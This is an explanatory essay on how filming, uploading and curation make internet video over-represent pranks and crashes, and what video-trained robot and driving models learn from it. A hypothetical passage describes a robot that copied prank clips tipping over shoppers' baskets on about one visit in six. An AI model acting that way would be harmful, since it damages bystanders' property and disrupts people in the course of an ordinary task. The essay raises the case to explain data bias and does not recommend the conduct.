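# Frequency versus approval in behavior learned from internet video

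## Learning behavior from video, and two meanings of "normal"

Suppose several million people have watched a prank clip in which a man tips a stranger's shopping basket onto a supermarket floor. On the afternoon of the prank, a few hundred other customers shopped there as usual, and nobody filmed them. Someone who knew supermarkets only from video would have seen the tipped basket and missed nearly everything that usually happens there.

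Developers train some AI models on very large collections of video, much of it from the internet, so that the models learn how objects move and how people behave. They then build robots and software agents on top of these models. What a model learns about a behavior depends on how often it appears in the training video, which is its frequency in the data. Its frequency in life, meaning how often people behave that way in a given situation, can be quite different, because people film and share some events far more readily than others. Approval, which is separate from both, is whether a stated group of people, or the law, considers the behavior permitted or right.

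Developers turn to video because robot data is scarce. In their survey *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which robots need experience to become capable but must be capable to gather much of it. The internet already has an enormous amount of video of people cooking, cleaning, driving and repairing things.

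### How predictive training works

Predictive training means training a model to predict the next or missing part of its data. With video, that part may be frames or the actions behind them. A program hides part of a clip, often whatever comes next, and the model predicts it from the visible frames. The program compares the prediction with what the clip contained and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that clip, and repeats the process with more clips.

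Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video in this way. Their model does not redraw the missing pixels. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches of a clip into lists of numbers that summarize them. Another, the predictor, estimates the numbers that belong to the hidden patches. If x is the clip with patches removed and y is the full clip, training minimizes

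‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

over the hidden patches. E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks where the missing patches were. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which supplies the right answers. (The slow copy helps to prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives every clip the same numbers and the error vanishes.) The bars with the small 1 add up the absolute differences between guess and answer.

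The formula has no term for whether the people in the clip behaved well. Error is calculated the same way whether someone tips over a basket or pays for it, and the model improves by anticipating both. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that, for models that predict upcoming frames, the training objective "implicitly models the distribution of behaviours in the video dataset".

### From footage to an agent

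A model that predicts video cannot act without a policy, the part of an agent that chooses its actions. Raw footage does not contain actions in a form a machine can carry out. OpenAI gives the example of a screen recording, which shows what happened but not which keys the player pressed. Developers have three main ways to handle this: they can infer the missing actions and imitate them, use the video model for planning, or pretrain a policy on human video and tune it on robot data.

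An early OpenAI project, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), inferred players' actions from video. The team first recorded the keypresses and mouse movements of contractors playing the building game Minecraft. It then used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. The model inferred keypresses with 90.6% accuracy. A fairly small amount of recorded play was enough because working out an action after seeing its result is much easier than predicting what a player will do next.

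The team then searched the internet with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video, which a filter cut to about 70,000 "clean" hours. The filter removed video that had logos or face-camera overlays or was in the wrong game mode, regardless of how the players behaved. The inverse dynamics model labeled all 70,000 hours with inferred actions, and the team trained a new model to predict each action from the past frames alone. This last step, known as behavioral cloning, produces a policy directly, because the model predicts what a player would press next and the software presses it. Baker and colleagues say their aim is to "mimic the distribution of behavior" in the videos.

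The resulting agent chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself, a common trick among players. It also found villages and took rare items from the chests there. Nothing in its training addressed whether taking them was all right. The agent made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Some of that gap is presumably due to skill, and some may be because people in online videos spend their time on other things. The team added a reward only later, giving the agent points for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It then made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

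A video game can record a player's keypresses, but no such record exists for a person wiping a table. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on 23,300 hours of first-person video to learn its own compact action codes, choosing those that best explain the change from one frame to the next. When they used the codes to train a robot policy, its success rate on real robots rose from 63.3% to 85.0% as the coded video increased from 1,000 to 5,000 hours.

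Planning with a world model separates prediction from choice. A world model predicts what will happen next, often given a proposed action. After training an encoder on internet video, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, with the arm's movements as an extra input. To move an object, the system receives a picture of the desired result, uses the model to predict the results of candidate movements, and carries out those whose predicted result is closest to the picture. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, although the team had collected no training data from those robots.

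Footage therefore affects such a planner less directly than it affects an imitator. A world model trained on thousands of prank clips might overestimate the chance of a prank in any given shop, but the planner would not tip over a basket unless the goal required it. However, a planner that scores only closeness to the goal picture does not penalize rude ways of reaching it.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) took the third way in *EgoScale*. Their NVIDIA model first trained on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, covering 6,015 tasks in homes, shops, workshops and factories. Software estimated the wearer's wrist and finger movements and converted the finger movements into joint angles for a robot hand. The model learned to predict the next stretch of movement from an image and a written instruction. It then trained on about 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings that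 closely matched each other, and finally on demonstrations of particular tasks, usually 100 per task.

Much of the improvement came from the human video. In tests without the matched recordings, the average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. With the full training procedure, the average success rate was 54% higher than without pretraining.

EgoScale's footage is very different from viral clips. Retail and consumer goods make up the largest category, at 20.1% of the hours, and frequent tasks include folding clothes, cleaning shoes and potting plants. So uneventful moments in shops do get filmed when someone sets out to record them, at least from the staff's point of view. Collections of this kind are growing fast. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reported that NVIDIA had released a tenth of an internal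 collection of a million hours.

Other developers still rely on internet video. According to The Robot Report, the company Rhoda AI pretrains its robot models on hundreds of millions of videos. It can then adapt them to a new task with as little as 20 hours of task data, according to RoboPapers' *Ep#79*.

McCarthy and colleagues point out that developers who train systems to imitate video commonly assume the people in it are fairly expert, but warn that much internet video does not show expert behavior. Raw video also lacks reward labels, which would help to sort good examples from bad. Even a reliable filter for expertise would not select for behavior that people approve of, since it could keep video of a skilled pickpocket.

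### What people do and what people approve

Social psychologists have standard terms for this gap. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. In everyday speech, "normal" can likewise mean either usual or acceptable.

People confuse the two because what they approve of is often also what they typically do. This overlap is much of the reason imitation is appealing. Copying what most customers do in a supermarket, for example, is a pretty good way to behave there. People use the same shortcut, which Cialdini and colleagues paraphrase as "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do."

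Their experiments separated the two norms. In a hospital parking garage with no trash cans, the researchers tucked a handbill under the windshield wiper of each visitor's car and watched what the driver did with it. When the team had covered the floor with litter beforehand, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when the team had cleaned the floor. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when a team member had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the floor. Public disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout the study, so the drivers were responding to evidence of how other people behaved.

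According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, a 2021 replication also found that the state of the surroundings affected littering. The original study had found slightly less littering with one piece of litter on the ground than with none, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The replication found instead that even one piece can encourage people to litter.

The two kinds of norm combine in four ways. The grid below gives an imagined piece of footage for each. "Common" and "rare" refer to how often something happens in life.

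| | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Head-camera video of a shop assistant folding shirts. The employer and the customers approve. | Security video of drivers dropping handbills in a littered garage. Most of the public disapproves. |
| **Rare** | A phone clip of a passer-by pulling a child out of a canal. Practically everyone approves. | A prank clip of a man tipping over a stranger's basket. The shopper and the staff disapprove. |

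A behavior's row in the grid (how common it is) does not determine its column (whether people approve of it). The rescue and the prank are both rare but differ in approval. Folding shirts and littering are both common but also differ in approval, and rolling through a stop sign would belong with littering. Internet footage can also make rare behaviors look common, because people like to film rescues and pranks. Approval depends on who is judging. Many viewers enjoy the prank, so the grid specifies whose approval it records.

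Mishaps do not fit the grid. A woman who slips on an icy step has done nothing wrong, and neither has a skateboarder who misses a rail. Compilations of "fails" put such accidents next to clips of somebody shoving a friend into a swimming pool. The two look alike on screen because in both, a person loses balance and falls while whoever is filming laughs and shakes the camera. A model could learn to recognize fail clips very well and still be unable to distinguish the falls that involved misconduct from those that didn't.

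### What counts as an explicit label

One obvious remedy is to give the model explicit labels. An explicit label is an annotation, rule or reward that someone supplies to classify conduct as good, bad, permitted or forbidden. For example, a reviewer might mark a clip as theft, or a developer might write a rule against entering staff areas or program a penalty for bumping into people.

Most of the labels in the systems above do not qualify under this definition. The keypresses in Minecraft, the hand positions in EgoScale and the "clean" tags describe the footage without recording whether the conduct should have happened. OpenAI's points for the pickaxe do qualify, though they show only that the designers wanted a pickaxe. Hand-picked demonstrations are a harder case because they come with no written judgment. But somebody chose them because they show what the robot ought to do, so they also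 add a judgment from outside the original footage.

Titles, comments and bystanders' reactions are incidental evidence rather than explicit labels, because people produced them for their own reasons and they happened to come with the video. They may still be informative. A title such as "worst customer ever" or an angry shout on the soundtrack suggests disapproval. But calling these things labels would assume the answer to the question in dispute, which is whether a model that learns to predict video without explicit labels can tell what people approve of from what they often do or film.

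## How recording and uploading change the frequency of conduct

A customer's behavior in a supermarket reaches a training set only if somebody films it and uploads the video, and whoever assembles the dataset finds and keeps it. The selection weight of a kind of conduct is the probability that a single instance of it gets through all these stages.

### From the shop floor to the dataset

Pranks are overrepresented even before anyone uploads a video, because pranksters stage them to film them, while ordinary shoppers rarely film themselves buying groceries. Cameras that run all the time have less of this bias, but some save only part of a journey. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, describe dashcams that record when a motion sensor detects hard braking or sudden acceleration. Someone who drove smoothly all year would leave almost no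 footage in that archive.

Researchers can avoid selecting which moments to film by fitting cameras to volunteers' cars and recording over long periods. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study collected about 47,000 hours of driving in and around Washington, D.C., this way. But the researchers released only a selected subset of events to the public, according to *CROWD*, a paper by Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) that introduces a large dataset of dashcam video.

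Whether footage is uploaded depends on what its owner wants. Alam and colleagues mention drivers who share clips to support an insurance claim, seek help from others or report someone to the police. Footage of an uneventful drive to work serves none of these purposes. Other people keep clips offline because they worry about privacy or retaliation, and a shoplifter has good reason not to post evidence of the theft. Selection weight therefore does not consistently rise or fall with disapproval. It is presumably high for both pranks and canal rescues, and low for both shoplifting and shelf-stacking.

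Once a video is online, its audience depends heavily on the platform. According to *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026), almost three-quarters of YouTube traffic comes from the platform's own recommendations. Popularity can also affect training data, because dataset builders often find videos through search, as the team behind the Minecraft agent did. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) warn that search-based samples systematically overrepresent popular videos, since a platform that earns money from attention has little reason to return a random selection.

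Curators then decide what to keep and where to cut, which can make a type of conduct more or less common in the dataset. In *SAVeD*, Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) searched more than 300,000 videos for crashes, near misses and errors involving cars with driver-assistance systems. They kept 2,119 clips and trimmed them to the events. By contrast, Alam and colleagues removed the crashes.

A short formula captures the combined effect. Let L(c) be the share of conduct c in life, w(c) its selection weight and D(c) its share in the data. Then

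D(c) = L(c) · w(c) / Σₖ L(k) · w(k)

The sum in the denominator runs over every kind of conduct k and makes the shares add up to one. It cancels when we compare two kinds of conduct, a and b:

D(a) / D(b) = [L(a) / L(b)] × [w(a) / w(b)]

The odds between two kinds of conduct in the data equal their odds in life multiplied by the ratio of their weights. That ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage. If pranks had a tenfold advantage at each of four stages, their overall advantage would be 10,000-fold.

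A hypothetical chain of shops has 1,000,000 visits, 100 of which contain a prank. People post videos of half the pranks and of 1 in 100,000 ordinary visits, which gives 50 prank clips and about 10 ordinary ones. Pranks make up 0.01% of visits but 83% of clips. Because a prank is 50,000 times as likely to be posted as an ordinary visit, the odds of a prank rise from about 1 to 10,000 in the shops to about 5 to 1 in the clips.

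These weights are invented, and the result depends heavily on the second one. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary visits reached the internet instead, there would be about 1,000 ordinary clips, and pranks would make up a little under 5% of the total. That is still nearly 500 times their share in real life, but most of the clips in a model's training data would show people shopping.

No one can work out how common pranks are from the clips alone. The same 60 clips could come from an unusual chain of shops where five visits in six involve a prank and every visit is equally likely to be uploaded. Telling the two chains apart requires outside information about how often pranks happen or how people choose what to film.

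The formula also counts each event once, but people repost popular clips and splice them into compilations, so a single tipped basket may appear in a dataset dozens of times. Unless the curators remove duplicates, the formula must multiply the weight by the average number of copies.

### What random samples of YouTube and TikTok contain

The shop example rests on the premise that people hardly ever record and upload ordinary conduct. Testing this requires a sample of videos drawn without search or recommendation, and the platforms provide little help. TikTok offers researchers a tool that is supposed to return random videos, but Zheng and colleagues report that when outside researchers audited it, more than 55% of the results had been posted on Saturdays.

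A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found a way around this by guessing web addresses. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, with 2⁶⁴ (about 18.4 quintillion) possibilities. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, calls the method "drunk dialing" because it resembles dialing random phone numbers in the hope that someone picks up. The group needed more than a billion guesses for each video it found, but quirks in YouTube's search system let it test roughly 32,000 identifiers at a time, and it found a video about once every 50,000 such tries.

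*Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 10,000 videos that the group collected over several months. The group also watched about a thousand of them and coded the content by hand. Because the sample was drawn from all possible addresses, the hit rate can also be used to estimate the total number of public videos. By 2025 that estimate had reached 19.4 billion.

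Researchers use a different method to sample TikTok, where the first half of a post's identifier records when someone created the post, to the second. They pick a random second and try tens of thousands of possible endings. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) collected more than 99% of the posts from one hour, along with those from one minute of each hour of a day.

The YouTube sample differs considerably from the site most viewers know. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* reports that nearly 30% of the hand-coded videos were about video games and about 3% were religious. Uploaders had categorized less than 13% of the full sample as gaming and almost 56% as "people and blogs", the default category. A developer who used the site's own categories to balance a dataset would therefore get the mix badly wrong.

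Much of the rest shows everyday life. Zuckerman and McGrady spliced together short clips from a dozen random videos to give collaborators an idea of it. The clips included snow falling outside a living room window, a homemade advertisement for a used BMW and a woman singing a hymn in church. Elsewhere in the sample they found condo board meetings, homework assignments, family birthdays and messages to friends. Their prepared coding questions about editing and how uploaders made money were mostly irrelevant because so little of the material was professional.

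People record and upload a huge amount of uneventful behavior, so the premise is wrong in its simplest form. A random sample of uploads would include plenty of this behavior for a model to train on, but it would not be a fair sample of people's days. People usually think a birthday or a church service is more worth recording than waiting in line, although most of them wait in line far more often than they attend birthday parties. The selection weight of ordinary conduct therefore varies a great deal from one kind to another, and the shop example may be about right for shopping but quite wrong for hymn singing.

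The mix also depends on who uploads. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) compared random samples of YouTube videos in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. The Hindi videos were much newer and shorter than the others, and Zuckerman and McGrady suspect that many Hindi speakers make public videos for friends and family rather than for a general audience. If so, Hindi YouTube may hold a larger share of unremarkable behavior than English YouTube. Most TikTok videos come from outside the United States, and a model trained on a random sample of all TikTok videos would learn a good deal about how people behave in Asia.

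### Sampling by upload and sampling by views

All of this changes if the sample is weighted by views. The median YouTube video has 41 views, and about 4% of videos have none. A video with 150 views has been watched more than roughly two-thirds of the videos on the site. The sixteen most popular videos in the 2023 sample accounted for more than half of the sample's views.

Videos with at least 10,000 views make up under 4% of uploads but draw nearly 94% of the traffic, according to McGrady's article in The Atlantic, excerpted in beSpacific's *What We Discovered on 'Deep YouTube'*. The average video in this group therefore gets close to 400 times as many views as the average video outside it. A developer who sampled training clips in proportion to views would give popular videos that same advantage, on top of any selection that had already occurred during filming and uploading.

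Less extreme methods have similar problems. Karkulahti and Kangasharju compared several common ways of sampling YouTube, such as following links to related videos or taking the most recent uploads, with a random sample. The methods gave significantly different figures for popularity, age, length and category. Pew Research Center (2019) deliberately studied popular channels, using 43,770 with at least 250,000 subscribers. In one week these channels posted nearly a quarter of a million videos totaling 48,486 hours, or roughly 12 minutes each. This is a reasonable way to find out what large channels produce, but it excludes small channels, such as one run by a condo board.

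The view counts show that attention is concentrated, but not whether it favors misconduct. The most-watched videos could be songs and cartoons as easily as pranks. There is some reason to expect mishaps and misbehavior to do well among videos of everyday life. Zuckerman and McGrady remark that if a classified ad or a board meeting goes viral, "it is likely that something went very wrong." They have watched a lot of random video, but they did not measure this.

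### Ordinary driving and crash clips

Driving offers a better test than shopping because so many cars carry cameras. Alam and colleagues believe that widely shared dashcam clips disproportionately feature collisions, near misses and confrontations, but they give no count. Their example is a Telegram channel with 40,716 subscribers. They also cite datasets full of accidents, but researchers built those datasets to contain accidents. The claim is still plausible, and it will be familiar to people who watch dashcam compilations.

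Yet the same team found a lot of ordinary driving. Between December 2023 and November 2026 they searched YouTube for phrases such as "dashcam driving in" followed by a city's name, and later went through the channels of people who regularly post long drives. They kept 36,204 hours from 82,484 uploads, covering 10,538 places in 238 countries and territories. Much of the footage belongs to a genre that viewers play to relax or as background. One such channel had about 834,000 subscribers, roughly twenty times as many as the Telegram channel. Two hand-picked channels are weak evidence about the internet as a whole, but uneventful driving evidently can find an audience.

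CROWD cannot show what share of dashcam uploads is ordinary, because the team deliberately excluded incidents and did not record how many videos they rejected in the manual search. They describe the result as a convenience sample, in which any given road has an unknown probability of being included. Almost 69% of the hours come from 1% of the places, 6% come from New York alone, and about 86% of the uploads contain only daytime driving. A model trained on CROWD would learn mostly how people drive in certain large cities during the day.

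The exclusions matter for approval as well as frequency. Along with crashes, the curators removed confrontations and police stops, which are among the few moments when other people clearly show what they think of a driver. But the criteria don't exclude a driver who rolls through a stop sign without endangering anybody. In CROWD, "ordinary" means without incident, so the footage presumably includes some illegal driving.

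Crash datasets have a different purpose, and their proportions reflect it. Half of the Nexar dataset's 1,500 clips show collisions or near-collisions, and the other half show normal driving. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of recordings to find them. The team kept only incidents that involved cars or trucks, were visible on camera and threatened the front of the recording car. They then randomly drew 750 clips of each type from what remained.

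A balanced set makes sense for training a system to spot an imminent crash, since a program that saw one crash in a hundred thousand clips could score very well by never predicting one. But the designers chose the 50% figure, so it doesn't show how often crashes happen on roads. The normal clips are unusual too, because the camera saved them only after hard braking or sudden acceleration. They show drivers who were reacting to something or who drive roughly, and are unlikely to include a calm trip along an empty street.

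A developer who pooled several such datasets without considering where they came from would get a strange picture of traffic. Moura and colleagues list more than a dozen others, including one with 4,990 clips and another with 4,500. Each is a sensible research tool, but together they could easily contain more clips than a modest collection of ordinary driving.

### Clips, hours and views

Counting clips can give a very different frequency from counting hours, because incidents are short and uneventful recordings are often long. SAVeD's 1,040 crash videos contain 614,236 frames, or about 20 seconds each if the cameras filmed at 30 frames per second. The average CROWD segment lasts 20 minutes. If a developer mixed 1,000 of the crash clips with 1,000 of the ordinary segments, the crash clips would make up half of the collection by number of clips but less than 2% by hours.

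Even a crash clip consists mostly of the ordinary driving beforehand and the aftermath. In the Nexar dataset, an average of 1.6 seconds passes between the moment when a driver should react and the collision or near-collision, which is about 4% of a 40-second clip. Similarly, a prank video filmed in a store usually shows other shoppers behaving well in the background, and a model that predicts the whole picture has to predict them too.

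YouTube as a whole shows the same split between counts and hours. The mean length of a video is 558 seconds, according to Zuckerman and McGrady, while Mind Matters' *Researchers reveal some closely guarded YouTube secrets* relays a median of 64 seconds. If both figures are right, the shorter half of all videos can account for at most about 6% of the total running time. A random sample of videos would then contain mostly short clips, even though long recordings, such as lectures, game sessions and drives, make up most of the running time.

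Suppose that, in the shop example, a prank clip lasts 30 seconds and gets 10,000 views, while a recording of an ordinary visit lasts 20 minutes and gets the median of 41 views.

| What we count | Pranks | Ordinary visits | Share of pranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in life | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Clips online | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Minutes of footage | 25 | 200 | 11% |
| Views | 500,000 | 410 | 99.9% |

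All four rows describe the same shops. To get the share by time, we multiply each term in the formula by d(c), the average length of the footage, so conduct c counts in proportion to L(c) · w(c) · d(c). To get the share by views, we multiply by the average audience instead.

The row that describes a model's training depends on how the program draws its examples. Some programs might choose a clip at random and then take a few seconds from it, so a 30-second prank counts as much as a 20-minute shopping trip. Others might choose moments at random from all the footage, so long recordings supply most of the examples. A developer can also cap the number of examples from any one video. Readers can't tell which row applies from a total such as "a million hours of internet video" unless the report also explains the sampling.

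Hours of video are also an imperfect measure of conduct. A 20-minute drive across a city may include thirty junctions, at each of which the driver either obeys the signal or doesn't, while a crash clip usually contains one crash. To find out how often a model's training video shows drivers stopping when they should, we have to count the occasions for stopping rather than clips or hours.

### The missing count of pranks

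No published study appears to have measured what share of uploaded video shows pranks, stunts or rule-breaking. The hand-coded YouTube figures cover only subjects and formats, so a video about a game might show a friendly match or a player cheating, and a homework assignment might be a chemistry demonstration or a dare.

The Amherst group ran into a related problem when it set out in 2021 to study harmful speech on YouTube. Its members collected channels that others had flagged for extremism, but even there harmful speech was hard to find. They could not say how common it was on the whole site because nobody outside the company knew how many videos the site had. Zuckerman calls this the "denominator problem", and it also applies to pranks. A search will turn up as many prank videos as anyone could want to watch, but it doesn't show what share of all YouTube videos are pranks.

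A small sample would not settle how common pranks are. If researchers watched 1,000 random videos and saw no pranks, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule. On a site with 19.4 billion public videos, that would be about 58 million prank videos. Pranks could therefore be very rare among uploads and still be numerous enough to fill a training set, if a developer searched for them or used a method that favored popular clips.

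Selection weight compares what is online with what happened, so estimating it for shop pranks requires knowing how often people play them, filmed or not, as well as a good count of uploads. For driving, the instrumented-car studies come closest to providing the offline figure, since they recorded ordinary trips as well as crashes. A researcher could divide the crash rate per hour in a random sample of dashcam uploads by the rate in those studies to get a first estimate of how overrepresented crashes are online.

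## What a predictor learns from a skewed sample

In the hypothetical chain of shops, 0.01% of visits contain a prank, but 83% of the clips online do. A model trained on those clips predicts what comes next from the frames it has already received, so it can learn one rate of pranks for scenes that look like a prank show and another for scenes that look like an ordinary shopping trip. It therefore need not expect a prank in 83% of all scenes.

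### Log loss and conditional frequencies

Many predictive models, including the Minecraft agent, learn by minimizing log loss. The model assigns a probability to each possible next event, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the event that happened. If a model gives a prank a probability of 83% and the clip contains one, the loss is 0.18. If the clip instead shows an ordinary visit, which the model gave a probability of 17%, the loss is 1.79.

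Suppose pranks make up a share p of the clips that look a certain way, and the model predicts a prank with probability q for all of them. Its average loss on those clips is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). The only solution is q = p, so the model does best when its prediction, q, equals p, the share of pranks among similar-looking clips.

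The same holds for more than two outcomes. Let D(c | x) be the share of conduct c among the training clips with context x, meaning everything the model has received so far, and let q(c | x) be the model's prediction. The average loss in that context is

H(D) + KL(D ‖ q)

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the conduct is and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the shares in the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The training loss averages these sums over all contexts, so it is lowest when the prediction matches the data in every context.

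In the shop example, the contexts might differ in their genre cues, which are features that show what kind of video it is, such as a presenter's introduction or a hidden camera. Suppose 48 of the 50 prank clips have such cues and none of the 10 ordinary clips do. A model that ignored the cues would do best by predicting a prank with 83% probability every time, for an average loss of 0.45. A model that used them would predict a prank with near certainty in the 48 clips and with 17% probability in the other 12, which contain 2 pranks and 10 ordinary visits. Its average loss would be 0.09, so training strongly favors using the cues.

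All this describes the best possible fit. A real model uses the same parameters for every context and sees many contexts only once, so it has to generalize from similar scenes. Other losses also lead to different predictions. V-JEPA 2 uses absolute error, which is lowest at the median, so if 17% of similar clips contain a prank, the best single prediction is an ordinary visit. Squared error is lowest at the average, which can be a blur of the two. Diffusion models, a common type of video generator, also use squared error, but they use it to learn to remove noise from corrupted clips. Repeating that step from pure noise produces varied videos, in roughly the proportions of the training data.

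### When context removes the skew

The selection formula also applies within a single context. If L(c | x) is the share of conduct c in life in context x, and w(c, x) is its selection weight there, then

D(c | x) = L(c | x) · w(c, x) / Σₖ L(k | x) · w(k, x)

The skew disappears in a context only if selection there does not depend on the conduct. Every kind of conduct then has the same weight, so the weights cancel and D(c | x) equals L(c | x). If two kinds have different weights, their odds in the data differ from their odds in life.

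A skewed sample can still show how often people do something in a given situation. Suppose a driver uploads complete journeys, but only rainy ones because they look atmospheric. Rain would be far too common in the data, but a model could still learn how often this driver stops for pedestrians in the rain, because the rain is visible in the frames and the decision to upload didn't depend on whether the driver stopped.

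The shop clips fail this test. Suppose 4 of the 100 pranks in the shops had no genre cues and people posted half of them. The odds of such a prank in the shops are then 4 to 999,900. Multiplying by the same 50,000-fold advantage as before gives odds of 2 to 10 in the clips without cues. The predicted rate of pranks among those clips is 17%, down from 83%, but still about 1,700 times the rate in the shops. The cues put most of the pranks in a separate context but don't change why the other two were posted.

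Plenty of ordinary footage would help more than the cues do. If people posted 1 in 1,000 ordinary visits, there would be about 1,000 ordinary clips alongside the 2 unmarked pranks, and the predicted rate would be 0.2%. That is still 20 times too high, but the improvement suggests that the condo board meetings and birthday parties in a random sample of YouTube could do a lot to correct a model's expectations, if the developer's sampling method picks them up.

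These rates are for whole clips. A model that predicts the next half-second would give a prank a much smaller probability at most moments, since even a prank clip is mostly people standing around. Some cues also come too late to help. If the prankster points out the hidden camera only at the end, the model has to predict the tipped basket without that information.

### A camera view that matches no genre

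Suppose a robot that learned from these clips is carrying groceries through a shop. Its camera shows no presenter, title or hidden-camera framing, so the closest match in the training data is the footage without those cues, where 17% of clips contain a prank.

The effect on the robot's behavior depends on how its policy turns probabilities into actions. If the policy picks actions at random in proportion to their predicted probability, the robot would tip over a basket on about one visit in six. If the policy always picks the most probable action, the robot would never tip one over here, though it might whenever something in view resembled a prank show. A planner with a world model would still tip one over only if its goal required it.

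The robot's view may not match the unmarked clips well either. A handheld phone shakes and turns toward whatever is interesting, while a robot's camera may sit at waist height with a metal gripper in the picture. The training loss directly constrains predictions only in contexts that occur in the training data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. Its predictions could drift from what would really happen while still looking smooth, which they attribute to thin coverage in the training data. They developed signals that predicted where the model would fail, used them to decide what new data to collect, and adapted the model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 recorded attempts.

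An unfamiliar view can also resemble the wrong genre of video. A robot with a camera on a tall mast sees a shop much as a security camera does. Most security footage is never shared, and the clips that people do share presumably show thefts and accidents more often than ordinary activity. A predictor trained on those clips could then treat an ordinary view from above as a sign of theft.

Continuous recordings from the robot would largely solve this problem. If its camera saves every visit, customers' behavior does not affect which visits are included, and a model trained on enough of these recordings should learn how often customers misbehave. This corrects only the model's estimate of frequency. If customers in that shop regularly eat grapes without paying, the recordings will make this look normal, in the sense of usual.

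### Copying the filmer or the person filmed

What a system learns from a clip also depends on whose actions it copies. When a dashcam clip shows a car running a red light, the driver is often someone else, and the car with the camera may be waiting at the junction. A system learns to wait if it copies the car with the camera, and to run the light if it copies the other car.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) shows how a system can end up imitating the filmer. Its world model predicts the next few seconds of video from a car's front camera. An inverse dynamics model, like the one in the Minecraft project, then works out from those frames how the filming car moved, and the robot car uses that motion as its plan. The predicted video also shows other cars, whose behavior the team considers useful information for the planner, but the system does not copy their paths. If one of them runs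 a red light, the system may learn to predict this from other traffic without doing it itself.

Viewpoint also affects which clips people upload. Drivers who post dashcam clips to support an insurance claim or report someone have little reason to publish evidence against themselves. In those clips, the drivers filming probably behave better than drivers in general, and the people they film behave worse. A policy that imitates the drivers filming could therefore drive quite considerately. A model that predicts other traffic from the same clips might predict too many violations at junctions, making a car that relies on it hesitate at green lights.

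Prank videos are often filmed by the prankster or a friend. Imitating a prankster who wears the camera means tipping over a shopping basket. If a friend holds the phone, imitating the filmer means standing still and pointing a phone at people, so a developer would more likely track the movements of the people in the picture. Tracking everyone would include the shoppers in the background, so a single clip could supply one example of a prank and several of ordinary shopping.

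The problem does not arise when the person filming is the one whose skills the developer wants, as with Minecraft screen recordings and EgoScale's head-mounted cameras. This may be one reason robot developers like such footage.

### Driving models that rarely predict a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured what happens when a kind of outcome is missing from the training data. The researchers note that standard driving datasets contain almost no collisions, and that when a dangerous moment appears, it nearly always ends safely because the driver resolved it in time. They call this survivorship bias, the distortion that arises when a dataset keeps only the episodes that ended well.

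The team chose 100 accident videos in which the filming car was involved in the collision. It started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. Each model received one camera image and the path the filming car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. Reviewers then recorded whether each generated video showed a collision, without knowing which model had made it.

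Two of the models, Vista and GEM, were existing driving world models. The team built the third and trained it on a mixture of routine driving and real accident videos. To check that the third model did not predict crashes everywhere, the team also tested all three on routine clips, including 50 from the same collection as the accident videos.

| Share of predicted videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Mixed-data model |
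|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second before a real collision (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Routine clips from the accident collection (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Routine clips from nuScenes, a standard driving dataset (100 clips) | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

Vista and GEM usually avoided the crash by slowing or stopping the filming car, even though the path they received led into the collision. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace with the filming car or the whole scene froze. These two groups accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. Sometimes the other road user changed course or vanished. In one scene where a van crossed the road, Vista removed the van and GEM stopped the filming car.

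The mixed-data model illustrates conditional prediction. Crash clips made up 41% of its training examples, after the team repeated clips with turns to balance the maneuvers. The model predicted collisions in 86% of the accident scenes and 8% of the routine ones, whereas a model that had learned only the overall frequency would have predicted them in about 41% of both. The look of the footage cannot explain the difference, because both sets came from the same collection and the model had also trained on calm stretches from before the accidents.

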